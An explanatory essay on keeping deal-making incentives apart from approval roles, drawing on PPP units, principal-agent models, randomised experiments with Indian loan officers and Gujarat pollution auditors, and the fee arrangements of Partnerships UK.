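# Keeping deal-making incentives apart from approval: public-private partnerships, regulators and AI release decisions

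## How deal-making pay and approval roles come into conflict

Many organisations want deals or products to go ahead but also have to judge whether each one should. A bank earns interest by lending but has to turn down bad borrowers. A government seeks private investors for its roads and hospitals and also has to check that the contracts are worth signing. A company that develops AI models makes money from releasing them and largely decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. These judgments are most likely to go wrong when the people making them gain from approval. Governments, regulators and firms have tried many ways to keep the two roles apart.

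A house sale has the same roles on a small scale. The estate agent's commission, perhaps 1.5% of the price, is a success fee, a payment due only if the parties conclude the deal. This makes the agent a promoter, a person or body whose job, pay or standing depends on a deal, project or product going ahead. The buyer's surveyor, who inspects the roof and foundations for a flat fee, is an approver, someone who decides, or formally advises, whether the deal may go ahead. This surveyor only advises, so the buyer keeps the final say, which is the power to make the decision rather than to advise on it or delay it. On completion day, the deeds and the mortgage money change hands. The equivalent in large projects is financial close, when the parties sign the contracts and financing agreements and money can flow.

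An approver can err by letting a bad deal through or by stopping a good one. Suppose an estate agent offers to find a surveyor and pay for the survey out of the commission. A frank report on a bad roof would then put the surveyor's fee at risk, and probably future work from the agent too.

### PPPs and PPP units

The stakes are much higher in a public-private partnership (PPP), a long-term contract in which a private firm finances or runs a public asset or service in return for payments tied to performance. These contracts often last decades, so the public keeps paying for a bad approval long after the people who gave it have left.

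Many governments have set up units to promote, advise on or vet public-private partnerships (PPPs). *Dedicated PPP Units*, a page of the World Bank's online reference guide, lists functions that fall into four groups: writing policy and training officials; promoting PPPs to ministries and investors; giving technical help on particular projects; and gatekeeping, which means reviewing projects for efficiency and affordability, then approving them or advising on approval. One unit may do several of these jobs. If it persuades a health ministry to build a hospital as a PPP and then reviews whether the country can afford that hospital, it is both promoter and approver.

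Gatekeeping units are mostly in finance ministries, as in South Africa, Portugal and India, while units that promote PPPs may belong to an investment promotion agency. Some countries have both. According to the guide of PPP Certification, an examination programme for PPP practitioners, Uruguay has a state-owned promotion agency that helps to structure projects and a separate finance ministry unit that approves their budgetary side. Chile put its main unit in the public works ministry, and the finance ministry then created a division to monitor the liabilities.

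### Why success fees exist

A client cannot easily see how hard an adviser works but can see whether a deal closed, so a payment at closing buys effort that a monthly retainer may not. Success fees also spread the cost of failure. A construction firm that bids for five contracts and wins one would otherwise pay its lawyers and bankers in full for four losing bids. With success fees, the advisers carry part of that loss and charge more on the winning bid. Some clients have no cash until the deal closes, so they can hire good advisers only by paying them out of the financing. This matters particularly for poorer governments. The World Bank's *Institutional Responsibilities*, another page of the same guide, warns that contracts will often favour the private side when the government negotiates without competent advisers, which private firms seldom do.

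These are good reasons to pay a promoter this way. An approver's effort is just as hard to observe, but a closed deal doesn't show it, because a careless approver closes more deals than a careful one.

### A worked example

Suppose a deal brings the public a gain of 10 if it turns out good and a loss of 40 if it turns out bad, and let p be the chance that it is bad. The expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p, which is positive only when p is below 0.2. An approver whose interests matched the public's would approve the deal when p is below 0.2 and reject it when p is above 0.2.

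The approver's own stakes are different. Let f be the approver's fee for closing, c the personal cost (blame, perhaps a lost job) if an approved deal turns out bad, and w the personal cost of a wrong refusal. Saying yes brings f − pc on average. Saying no brings −(1 − p)w, since the refused deal would have been good with probability 1 − p. The approver therefore says yes whenever p is below

p* = (f + w) / (c + w)

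| Approver's terms | f | c | w | Approves up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for closing, blame for bad deals | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No fee, blame for bad deals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No fee, blame for bad deals and wrong refusals | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Fee for closing, blame for both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The approver who receives the success fee accepts deals with nearly an even chance of going bad, and at p = 0.5 the public expects to lose 15. If the employer removes the fee but keeps the blame, the threshold drops to zero. The approver then refuses every deal that carries any risk, even one with a 5% chance of going bad, from which the public would expect to gain 7.5. Removing the fee therefore replaces wrong approvals with wrong refusals, unless the approver also faces a penalty for refusing deals that would have gone well. A penalty of 0.25 for each such refusal brings the threshold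 back to 0.2, because its ratio to the blame of 1 for a bad deal matches the ratio of the public's gain of 10 to its loss of 40.

A fee of 0.2 with no penalty for refusals would also give a threshold of 0.2, so a success fee can in principle produce the right threshold. But this result is fragile, because the approver is certain to collect the fee at financial close, while any blame comes years later. If the approver expects an even chance of having moved on by then, c falls to 0.5 and the same fee gives a threshold of 0.4.

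The penalty for wrong refusals is weakened because refused projects are never built, so nobody finds out whether they would have been good. If one wrong refusal in five comes to light, the approver's effective w is only 0.05 and the threshold falls to just under 0.05.

The formula also assumes that p is known and honestly estimated, but a real approver has to work to find it, and field experiments with loan officers and pollution auditors in India have shown that pay changes judgement itself. The formula allows only yes or no, though approvers can also ask for changes. It covers only one size of deal. If the loss were 90 instead of 40, the right threshold would be 0.1, but an approver on the terms in the third row would still approve deals with p up to 0.2.

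### Why mixing tasks distorts effort

The most serious omission is probably the work of finding p. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employees receive a fixed wage when the employer could measure and reward at least part of their output. They answered that most jobs contain several tasks, and that paying for one draws attention away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will teach what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and good writing.

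In their model, a worker divides attention among tasks. For each task, the employer has either a noisy measure of performance or none. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a commission on whatever it can measure. Even without a commission, the worker will do a certain amount of work and is happy to divide it as the employer asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time, but care and helpful advice are much harder to measure, and the job is worth nothing without them. If there is no bonus, the contractor works a comfortable number of hours and splits them as the owner would like. But any bonus for speed, however small, makes each hour spent on care cost the contractor money, so the contractor attends only to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is a flat payment, even for a contractor who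 does not mind risk at all.

Paying a closing bonus to someone who both makes and approves deals leads to more closings and less scrutiny, even if everyone is honest. A signature is visible immediately, but it may take ten years to learn whether a thirty-year contract was judged well. A contractor rewarded for finishing on time has a similar reason to take less care. Approval is, if anything, a harder case, because careful scrutiny takes time and sometimes also stops the deal that would have paid the bonus.

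Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. In their model, it was never best to make both responsible for the same task. The best division gave one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong commissions, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker commissions and a lighter load. This is close to a formal case for separating promoters from approvers. They acknowledged that the model assumes the employer can regroup tasks freely, which real employers cannot always do, and that all tasks compete for attention. In their teacher example, the advice reverses when one task makes another easier, and rewarding the measurable task becomes more attractive. This could apply to deal-making, since someone who has structured a project may well find it easier to scrutinise.

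### Why two advocates can beat one neutral investigator

Separating deal-making from approval leaves open what the approver's pay should depend on. A flat salary removes the financial incentive to approve, but it gives the approver little reason to investigate. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied a decision maker who must hire people to find arguments on both sides of a question. The decision maker can observe what they find but cannot write an enforceable contract on it, so the pay of those hired can depend only on the decision.

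Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that a neutral investigator then creates a problem because conflicting findings cancel out. If the investigator finds a strong argument for a project and a strong argument against it, the decision stays at the status quo, as if the investigator had found nothing.

Paying one person to investigate both sides of a decision can cost more than paying a separate advocate for each side. Suppose each investigation takes effort worth 1 and turns up hard evidence with probability 0.4, and the decision moves away from the status quo only when evidence appears on one side alone. A single investigator, who has to plan both searches at the outset, needs a reward of 12.5 each time the decision moves, because with a smaller reward the investigator does better by looking at only one side. The expected payment is 6, for effort worth 2. Two advocates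 need about 4.2 each when their own side wins, and the expected total payment is 2. If the chance of finding evidence is one half or more, no reward of this kind will get the single investigator to look at both sides.

Courts and cabinets both use advocates. In a cabinet, the spending ministries argue for bigger budgets and the finance ministry argues for cuts. Beniers and colleagues asked why the two sides so often take turns. If both search for information at once, an early find by one discourages the other, who will keep looking only if a return to the status quo is also rewarded. The decision maker then overpays. If one side goes first and the other responds, the overpayment shrinks, but the decision is slower or based on less information.

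This argument supports hiring a paid opponent of the deal, but not treating that opponent as a neutral approver. Someone rewarded for stopping deals has an approval threshold as skewed as a deal-closer's, in the other direction, so a third person who hears both has to make the final decision. The model also assumes that advocates cannot hide or forge what they find. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) considers an adviser who can conceal findings, and who shares the decision maker's goals but starts from a different opinion. The more the two disagree, the harder the adviser searches and the less of the findings the adviser passes on.

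### Six things that can be separated

Promoter and approver can share some ties and not others, so separation is a matter of degree. Six ties matter:

1. Pay: whether the approver's fee, bonus or salary rises when deals close.
2. Budget: where the approver's organisation gets its money. A PPP unit that lives on charges to the agencies it reviews may be keener to get involved, but the PPP Certification guide warns of a conflict with its control function. Agencies that have to pay may also steer clear of it.
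3. Reporting line: whose instructions the approver takes, and whether the promoter answers to the same boss.
4. Careers: who decides on the approver's next job. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, analysed officials whose concern is reselection, promotion or a post in the private sector, none of which need appear in a pay contract.
5. Information: whether the approver can get at the facts without going through the promoter.
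6. Final say: whether the approver can stop a deal, or can only advise against it or slow it down. Gatekeeping PPP units come in both kinds.

Removing one link between an approver and a deal-maker does little if another remains. For example, a surveyor may be paid a flat fee, but their career still depends on the estate agent if that agent's recommendations bring in all their work.

### The case for keeping the roles together

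Separating approval from deal-making has drawbacks. Whoever put a deal together usually knows it best, while an outside approver starts from the promoter's documents and may never learn where the promoter thinks the weak points are. Handing the deal over also takes time, which can matter when bidders' prices expire. And an approver that gains nothing from approving deals drifts towards refusing everything.

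*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model in which competing missions harm an agency's performance, but one agency can still do better than two if the tasks need coordination. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998) find that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, most of all when outsiders cannot tell which mission the agency is pursuing, and that such agencies get less autonomy as a result.

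PPP practitioners accept some mixing of promotion and approval, particularly early on. Ministries that have always bought roads the traditional way tend to be biased against PPPs, and the World Bank accepts that a unit with a mandate to promote PPPs can help overcome this. The same mandate can push projects forward because they look feasible as PPPs, whether or not they are public priorities, so the Bank suggests a clear process with proper approvals. It also recommends that gatekeepers provide ministries with money and experts as well as scrutiny, which is an argument against a unit that only approves. The PPP Certification guide adds that a unit without the resources to appraise projects may become a bottleneck. It expects a new unit to have several roles and to move towards supervision as other agencies gain experience.

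The guide offers a choice of safeguards for a unit that combines guidance, advice and approval: internal firewalls, other bodies with a part in the approval, or extra scrutiny from auditors. A firewall loses some of the shared knowledge that made combining the roles attractive, while a second approver or an outside audit preserves that knowledge but takes more time.

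## Two experiments in India: loan officers' bonuses and pollution auditors' pay

Researchers can seldom tell from ordinary records how much pay influences an approver's decisions. A bank that rewards its loan officers for volume may also have laxer rules, weaker borrowers and a chief executive who wants growth, and any of these could explain its bad loans. Two research teams in India avoided this problem by assigning pay terms at random. One studied bank loan officers, who approve or refuse applications, and the other studied pollution auditors, who report to a regulator that makes the final decision.

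### Three pay schemes for loan officers

For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2011, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian banks. The median officer was 35 and had ten years' experience. The officers judged real applications from small businesses for unsecured loans of roughly $3,000 to $10,000. A large lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which loans had defaulted, but the officers saw only what the lender had seen at the time. Each session lasted about an hour and covered six files: four loans that borrowers were repaying, one in default, and one application that the lender had turned down. The officers were not told the mix. They made 14,675 decisions in total.

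The researchers drew each officer's pay scheme at random for each session. These were the payments per file in rupees, for people whose normal jobs paid about Rs 125 an hour:

| Scheme | Approves a loan that performs | Approves a loan that defaults | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| High-stakes pay | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The volume bonus works like a small success fee because the officer collects it whether or not the loan is repaid. An officer who cared only about money would approve every application under the volume bonus, loans with up to a 50% chance of default under the baseline, and loans with up to about a one-in-three chance under high-stakes pay.

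The officers' actual decisions, as simple averages, looked like this:

| | Baseline | High-stakes pay | Volume bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans refused | 22% | 25% | 13% |
| Defaulting loans approved | 72% | 61% | 81% |
| Approved despite the lender's own refusal | 49% | 52% | 71% |
| Profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

The share of correct decisions was almost identical under the three schemes, at 64% or 65%. Four of every six files were good loans, so an officer who approved more loans, good and bad, avoided enough wrong refusals to make up for the extra wrong approvals. The volume bonus changed the type of mistake much more than the number. A lender that charges 15% to 30% interest, as this one did, can tolerate the extra wrong approvals, but a government facing the unequal stakes in the earlier worked example may not be able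 to.

Cole and colleagues estimate that the volume bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between officers and files, and chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The effect on profit is less certain. They found no clear change in profit per approved loan across the whole sample, but in the sessions where officers had to pay to see parts of the file, the bonus cut that profit by $166, or roughly 2.6% of the median loan.

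High-stakes pay made officers more selective. They became 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted, though under a stricter estimate the fall was 6 points and could be due to chance. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176. Overall approvals hardly fell, so the Rs 100 penalty didn't make officers refuse everything.

### Effort, risk ratings and delayed pay

The researchers measured effort by counting how many of a file's ten sections each officer opened. High-stakes pay added about 0.4 sections to an average of five. In roughly half the sessions, officers paid Rs 3 for each section beyond the basic ones. High-stakes pay raised effort there too, but it is unclear by how much. Cole and colleagues describe the rise as 0.8 to 1.2 extra sections, but elsewhere they give the same figures as money spent and put the rise at 0.25 to 0.35 sections, which fits the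 price better. They detected no fall in effort under the volume bonus, although in their conclusion they describe effort under such schemes as low.

Officers also scored each file for credit quality from 0 to 100. The scores had no effect on pay, and the researchers told the officers that nobody would review them. Higher scores under a bonus for approving loans would therefore suggest that officers had come to see the loans as safer, or at least wanted to justify approving them. In the looser comparison, the volume bonus raised scores by about 0.15 standard deviations. When the researchers adjusted for the officer and the file, the estimate fell to almost zero and became more precise. They present inflated ratings as one of their main findings, but the stricter estimate doesn't support it. There is much stronger evidence that pay changed which loans officers approved than that it changed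 their beliefs about the loans.

In some sessions the researchers paid the officers three months late. The delay removed the extra effort that high-stakes pay had produced. It may also have made the volume bonus less harmful. Profit per approved loan was $55 below the baseline with late payment and $166 below with immediate payment, though this difference is only marginally statistically significant. If a three-month delay can weaken an incentive, a penalty that falls due years after a PPP deal closes may have very little effect.

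In another variation, officers received Rs 200 at the start and could lose it through bad decisions. This resembles a clawback, in which an employer takes back a bonus after a deal goes wrong. Compared with officers under ordinary high-stakes pay, these officers read slightly more and their approval rate was about 3 points lower, but both differences could be due to chance. Profits were no better.

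Officers had motives besides money. Even under the volume bonus, they refused 16% of files and read between four and five sections of each. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers cared about their reputations and careers. Older officers read less, which fits this explanation because they have less of their careers left. Officers from private banks read more than those from public banks, but when information cost money, they cut their spending on it sharply under the volume bonus.

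### Limits of the loan experiment

The researchers allocated pay schemes at random and the same officers worked under several of them, so they could attribute the differences to pay, though not to any single part of it. High-stakes pay combined a bigger reward for good loans, a penalty for defaults and no payment for refusals, and any of the three might have made officers more selective.

The setting was also artificial. No money went out to borrowers, and no manager was pressing for growth. The officers never met an applicant, which is normal for this type of loan because sales agents find the customers and collect the documents. This makes the effect of bonuses on loan review easier to isolate, but it leaves out Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of divided attention. An officer who had spent months trying to win a borrower's business might respond to a bonus differently.

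Cole and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2012 study by Agarwal and Ben-David of an American bank that changed how it paid its loan officers. Paying them for volume led to more risk-taking and worse loan performance.

### How Gujarat audited its polluters

Gujarat's pollution auditors received no success fee. The plant they audited chose them, paid them, and could hire someone else the following year.

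The High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, created the audit system in 1996 because inspections by the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, weren't enforcing the limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler stack, and sent their report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the system required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

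These rules did not cover payment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about Rs 24,000 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, would have cost around Rs 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as Rs 10,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

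The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a token review. Manufacturers then sued to end the scheme, arguing that it was useless because the board did nothing with the reports. The High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the board to act on the audits' findings, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### The new audit system

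Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Central payment. Auditors received a flat Rs 45,000 per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported. This covered the cost of proper measurement and left a small margin.
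3. Re-checks. Engineering colleges that had no clients among these plants repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The researchers scored auditors by the gap between their readings and the re-checks. The more accurate half received Rs 52,500 per audit, the next quarter Rs 40,000 and the least accurate quarter Rs 35,000, so the average stayed at Rs 45,000.

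The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of plants in both groups so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independent measurements under each system.

Under the old system, the re-checks found that 56% of readings met the legal limit, but auditors reported nearly 85% as meeting it. Auditors therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little notice. For suspended particulates (soot and dust), 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the re-checks, 19% fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

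The new system cut the rate of false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of auditors' readings at plants in the new system fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Part of the gap between audits and re-checks might come from plants running their pollution controls harder on audit days, rather than from lying. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but had no warning of a re-check. But this can't easily explain the cluster of readings just under the limit. Plants under the new system also had more reason to clean up for the auditor, which would have made the improvement in reporting look smaller than it was.

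Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and nine had done so in the first. Readings by the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if they came from a plant in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest firms. The result also counts against an argument by Bazerman and others that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial, since auditors' reporting, at least in Gujarat, changed a good deal with the terms of the job.

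### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged their own survey of emissions. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. This is a sizeable difference because pollution varied widely, with some plants far over the limit. At plants whose effluent got no further treatment, biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

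The share of readings within the limit rose by under 3 percentage points from 57%. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which probably stayed above the limit. This matches how the board punished violations. It issued a closure notice or disconnected utilities in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit. A plant honestly reported for a small breach was unlikely to face either penalty, so it had little reason to clean up.

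The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real because the same plants had long records of violations.

Plants could also avoid the audit. About 30% in each group filed no report in a typical year, and the new system didn't clearly change that. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some especially dirty plants filed no report under the old system.

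They roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change did the work

The trial doesn't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depended on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings, or passed some of it back to the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid less than the cost of measurement, they couldn't have done the job properly. This argument is persuasive, but it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, not on the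 experiment's results.

The researchers re-checked both groups only at the end of the second year, so the 80% fall in false compliance reflects the full package, including pay for accuracy. But auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, by about 0.22 standard deviations, before anyone had promised them pay for accuracy. Assignment, central payment and re-checks therefore seem to have worked without accuracy pay.

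Paying auditors for accuracy probably had some further effect. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, presumably because plants were cleaning up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began. The jump could have another cause, since the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and the number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27.

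Random re-checks alone may also help a regulator that can't change who pays the auditor, though the evidence for this is much weaker than for the main results. Near the end of the trial, some auditors of plants under the old system had a client re-checked. Afterwards they reported more accurately at plants under that system, even though the plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors had realised that a re-check could happen anywhere.

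The data don't isolate the effect of either random assignment or central payment. The package cut two of the six ties between promoter and approver at once, pay and careers. It also gave the regulator information that didn't come through the plant or its auditor. The auditors still had no final say, and the effect on pollution depended on a board willing to disconnect the worst offenders.

### After the trial

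In a companion paper of 2013, the same team found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's ordinary audit market, which suggests that some plants were willing to pay for a credible report. The team also ran a parallel trial of more frequent inspections at some of the same plants, so it excluded those plants when measuring the audit system's effect on emissions.

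Gujarat adopted part of the scheme. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that worked on the trial, the board issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019), a funder of the trial, reports that the board also began to pay auditors a predetermined fee. We can't tell from the trial how well random assignment and a fixed fee would work without re-checks, so it matters a lot whether the board keeps checking its auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues also warned that results might fade over time, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

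Outside Gujarat, 3ie says the trial influenced discussions among other Indian state boards and at national level, as well as the United States Environmental Protection Agency, but this influence falls well short of adoption. When Duflo and colleagues published the trial, they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor. They accepted that random assignment every year wouldn't suit every kind of audit. Financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so they suggested assignments longer than a year in such cases. The question of who pays the auditor now also arises for outside audits of AI developers.

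## Partnerships UK: a PPP developer paid when contracts were signed

From 2000, Partnerships UK (PUK) negotiated contracts for the British public sector and could collect its fee from the contractor, much as the inspected plants in Gujarat paid their own auditors. PUK received the fee at financial close, and it normally made a loss if the parties signed nothing.

PUK grew out of the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), the main British form of PPP. A Conservative government introduced PFI in 1992 and Labour expanded it after 1997. According to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, steered public authorities towards it. Many of these authorities were new to such deals. IJGlobal's *Anyone for PUK?*, a trade-press article from the time of PUK's founding, explains that most hospital trusts would only ever do one big PFI deal, so each had to learn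 how to do it almost from scratch.

Labour's first remedy was the Treasury Taskforce, a small team with a two-year term that included dealmakers from the private sector. Sir Malcolm Bates, whose review had led to the Taskforce, then considered whether to close its projects team, extend its life, replace it with a public agency that charged fees, or turn it into a PPP. The government chose the PPP. PUK opened in June 2000, and by March 2001 the Treasury was offering financial institutions 51% of the shares for at least £22.5 million, a minister reported in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. The Treasury and the Scottish government kept the other 49%.

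Unlike the Taskforce, which had advised public bodies for free, PUK charged them. It also had its own capital and made investments. Its staff grew from 15 in 2001 to 60 in 2006, according to its five-year review (Partnerships UK, 2006).

PUK worked as a developer on individual projects, sitting on public bodies' project boards and helping to run their negotiations. It also helped the Treasury with PFI policy, standard contract terms and the evaluation of local authority projects, though formal responsibility for policy and guidance went back to the Treasury and another government office. As an investor, it set aside £25 million for businesses with roots in the public sector and owned half of Partnerships for Schools, which ran a programme to rebuild or renew every secondary school in England.

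### The development partnership agreement

A question-and-answer sheet that Partnerships UK wrote for public bodies insists that the company "is not an adviser; it is a PPP developer". Its contract with a public body, the development partnership agreement, worked like this:

1. The public body approached PUK, ideally early on, and the two negotiated terms for that project.
2. PUK joined the project board and shared responsibility for running the procurement. The public body kept the policy decisions, such as which services the project should cover.
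3. PUK paid part of the cost of developing and negotiating the deal. It could also provide extra funding to get a project started.
4. PUK negotiated with the bidders alongside the public body.
5. If the parties signed a PFI contract, the winning contractor paid PUK at financial close, either in one lump sum or as a royalty spread over the project's operating life. The public body and the contractor chose between the two, and PUK had no say. In other kinds of PPP, PUK could take a share of the new business.
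6. If the deal failed, PUK normally lost some or all of its money and received no reward. It could not simply walk away when a project became difficult, because the agreement prevented it.

The contractor presumably built the payment into its price, so the public body would still have paid PUK, but later and less visibly.

The agreement gave PUK a stronger incentive to close the deal than a success fee alone would have, because PUK lost cash as well as the fee if the deal failed. The sheet presents this as a benefit, since it gave PUK "a real interest in delivering a successful deal". But the payment depended on the contract being signed, whatever happened to the project afterwards. A royalty might have kept PUK interested for longer if it had stopped when a project failed, but the sheet doesn't say whether it would have.

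### The Barts fee

PUK's best-documented deal was the £1 billion rebuilding of two London hospitals, St Bartholomew's (Barts) and the Royal London. In 2000 the health secretary asked PUK to help the trust that ran them. PUK signed a development partnership agreement with the trust that year, took a seat on the project board and led the commercial and legal work. It led the whole transaction for the last year before the contract was signed. PUK contributed £18 million towards the project's costs in return for a fixed fee, payable once the procurement was successfully completed.

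PUK's account doesn't give the size of the fee. If it was £24 million, PUK would have needed a 75% chance of closing the deal to expect to break even at the outset. Once it had spent the £18 million, it would make a profit of £6 million if the deal was signed and lose £18 million if it was abandoned. The full £24 million would then depend on the signature, just as PUK took charge of the transaction. The £18 million alone was roughly two-fifths of the value of the whole company, which was about £44 million at the Treasury's minimum price for 51% of the shares.

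Fixing the fee in advance removed PUK's incentive to defend the size of the project. When the trust had to reduce the project's scope, PUK helped to cut both its capital value and its running costs. Had the fee instead been 2.4% of the capital value, which also comes to £24 million on £1 billion, PUK would have lost £2.4 million for every £100 million it helped to cut. Even with a fixed fee, PUK had a strong incentive to see some version of the project close.

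Public bodies were also in their weakest negotiating position in the final months of a PFI deal, because by then they had usually chosen a preferred bidder and sent the others away. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Improving the PFI Tendering Process* (2007) that these one-to-one negotiations took up almost half of the tendering time. One-third of projects went through significant changes at this stage, and the public bodies had no wholly satisfactory way to check what the changes should cost. A negotiator needs to be able to threaten to leave, but PUK would lose income if it did. The audit covered PFI in general, so it isn't evidence of how PUK behaved at Barts.

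### Who could say no

PUK did not have the final say on any PFI contract. The Treasury's rules, set out in *PFI* (2003), required officials to test value for money at key stages of a procurement and to keep open other ways of paying for the project. The main test compared the PFI bid with the public sector comparator, an estimate of what the project would cost if the public sector bought it conventionally. A separate government office ran Gateway reviews to check at several points whether a project was deliverable. By 2010 all PPPs that central government funded directly needed Treasury approval.

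In January 2000 Andrew Smith, the minister in charge of public spending, cited a consultants' finding that PFI projects saved an average of 17% against the comparator, according to Public Finance (2000), a magazine for government accountants. Three years later the Treasury accepted that the original comparator had not consistently counted the costs of doing a PFI deal or the harm from the resulting delays, so some small projects might have gone ahead on an incomplete assessment. It proposed a general presumption against PFI for small schemes, probably those below about £20 million, and adopted one for information technology. These changes closed off part of PUK's market, which suggests that PFI's promoters did not control the Treasury's rules.

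PUK came closest to an approver's role in local government. English councils that wanted a PFI project needed PFI credits, a promise of central government grants to cover the project's capital cost. The Treasury's Project Review Group had to approve each project before the council could receive credits and begin procurement, and PUK did the detailed evaluation for the group. Councils often had to change their plans during this process, for example by committing money for longer or by getting outline planning permission first. The Scottish government also had PUK review projects that were in procurement.

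In England, PUK evaluated projects before procurement began, long before any closing fee was due, and the review group made the decision. PUK also knew a lot about what made projects fail. But it earned its income from PFI deals, so it gained from a steady supply of them even when no fee depended on the one it was evaluating. Some of the school projects may have come from the programme that its own joint venture ran. It is unclear whether PUK ever evaluated a project on which it was also due a closing fee, or what would have prevented this.

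PUK also helped to decide where PFI should go next and to judge how it had performed. In 2003 the Treasury planned to research, "along with and through Partnerships UK", whether PFI suited new areas such as waste, social housing and prison refurbishment. Two years later PUK and the Treasury sponsored a review of operating PFI projects, which found that they were mostly performing well. It also found that public managers needed more help, and the Treasury set up a support team for them inside PUK.

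### The safeguards

PUK could not change its public mission without the Treasury's consent, and the Treasury's shares carried special rights. The Treasury also nominated two non-executive directors and appointed an Advisory Council of people from departments, local councils and other public bodies. According to a ministerial answer of February 2002 in Hansard (2002), the Treasury's most senior official chaired the Advisory Council, which reviewed how well PUK was carrying out its public mission. The council had to send the Treasury a public report at least once a year.

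These arrangements governed the company, not its individual deals. An annual review of PUK's mission was unlikely to detect that a closing fee had affected the advice on one hospital. In December 2002 another minister told Parliament that the Treasury, as a minority shareholder, did not control the company (Hansard, 2002).

PUK also relied heavily on the safeguard that nobody had to use it. The company argued that public bodies came back because it gave them good service. Repeat business is a good test of whether PUK got deals signed, but a weaker test of whether the deals should have been signed, because a trust that badly wants a new hospital will be grateful to whoever delivers one. Gujarat's audit system also allowed client choice, since polluting plants were free to choose their auditors.

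### The argument over PUK's pay

PUK defended its pay by arguing that it shared the client's risk. Other advisers could send bills for years while a procurement went nowhere, but PUK lost money if a deal dragged on or collapsed. Even the company's critics liked this. In a Commons debate in February 2000 (Hansard, 2000), the Conservative MP Howard Flight welcomed that PUK would bear its own costs during negotiations, because he thought this "should encourage a deal-doing mentality". He said private firms had long complained that public bodies had too little incentive to close deals efficiently.

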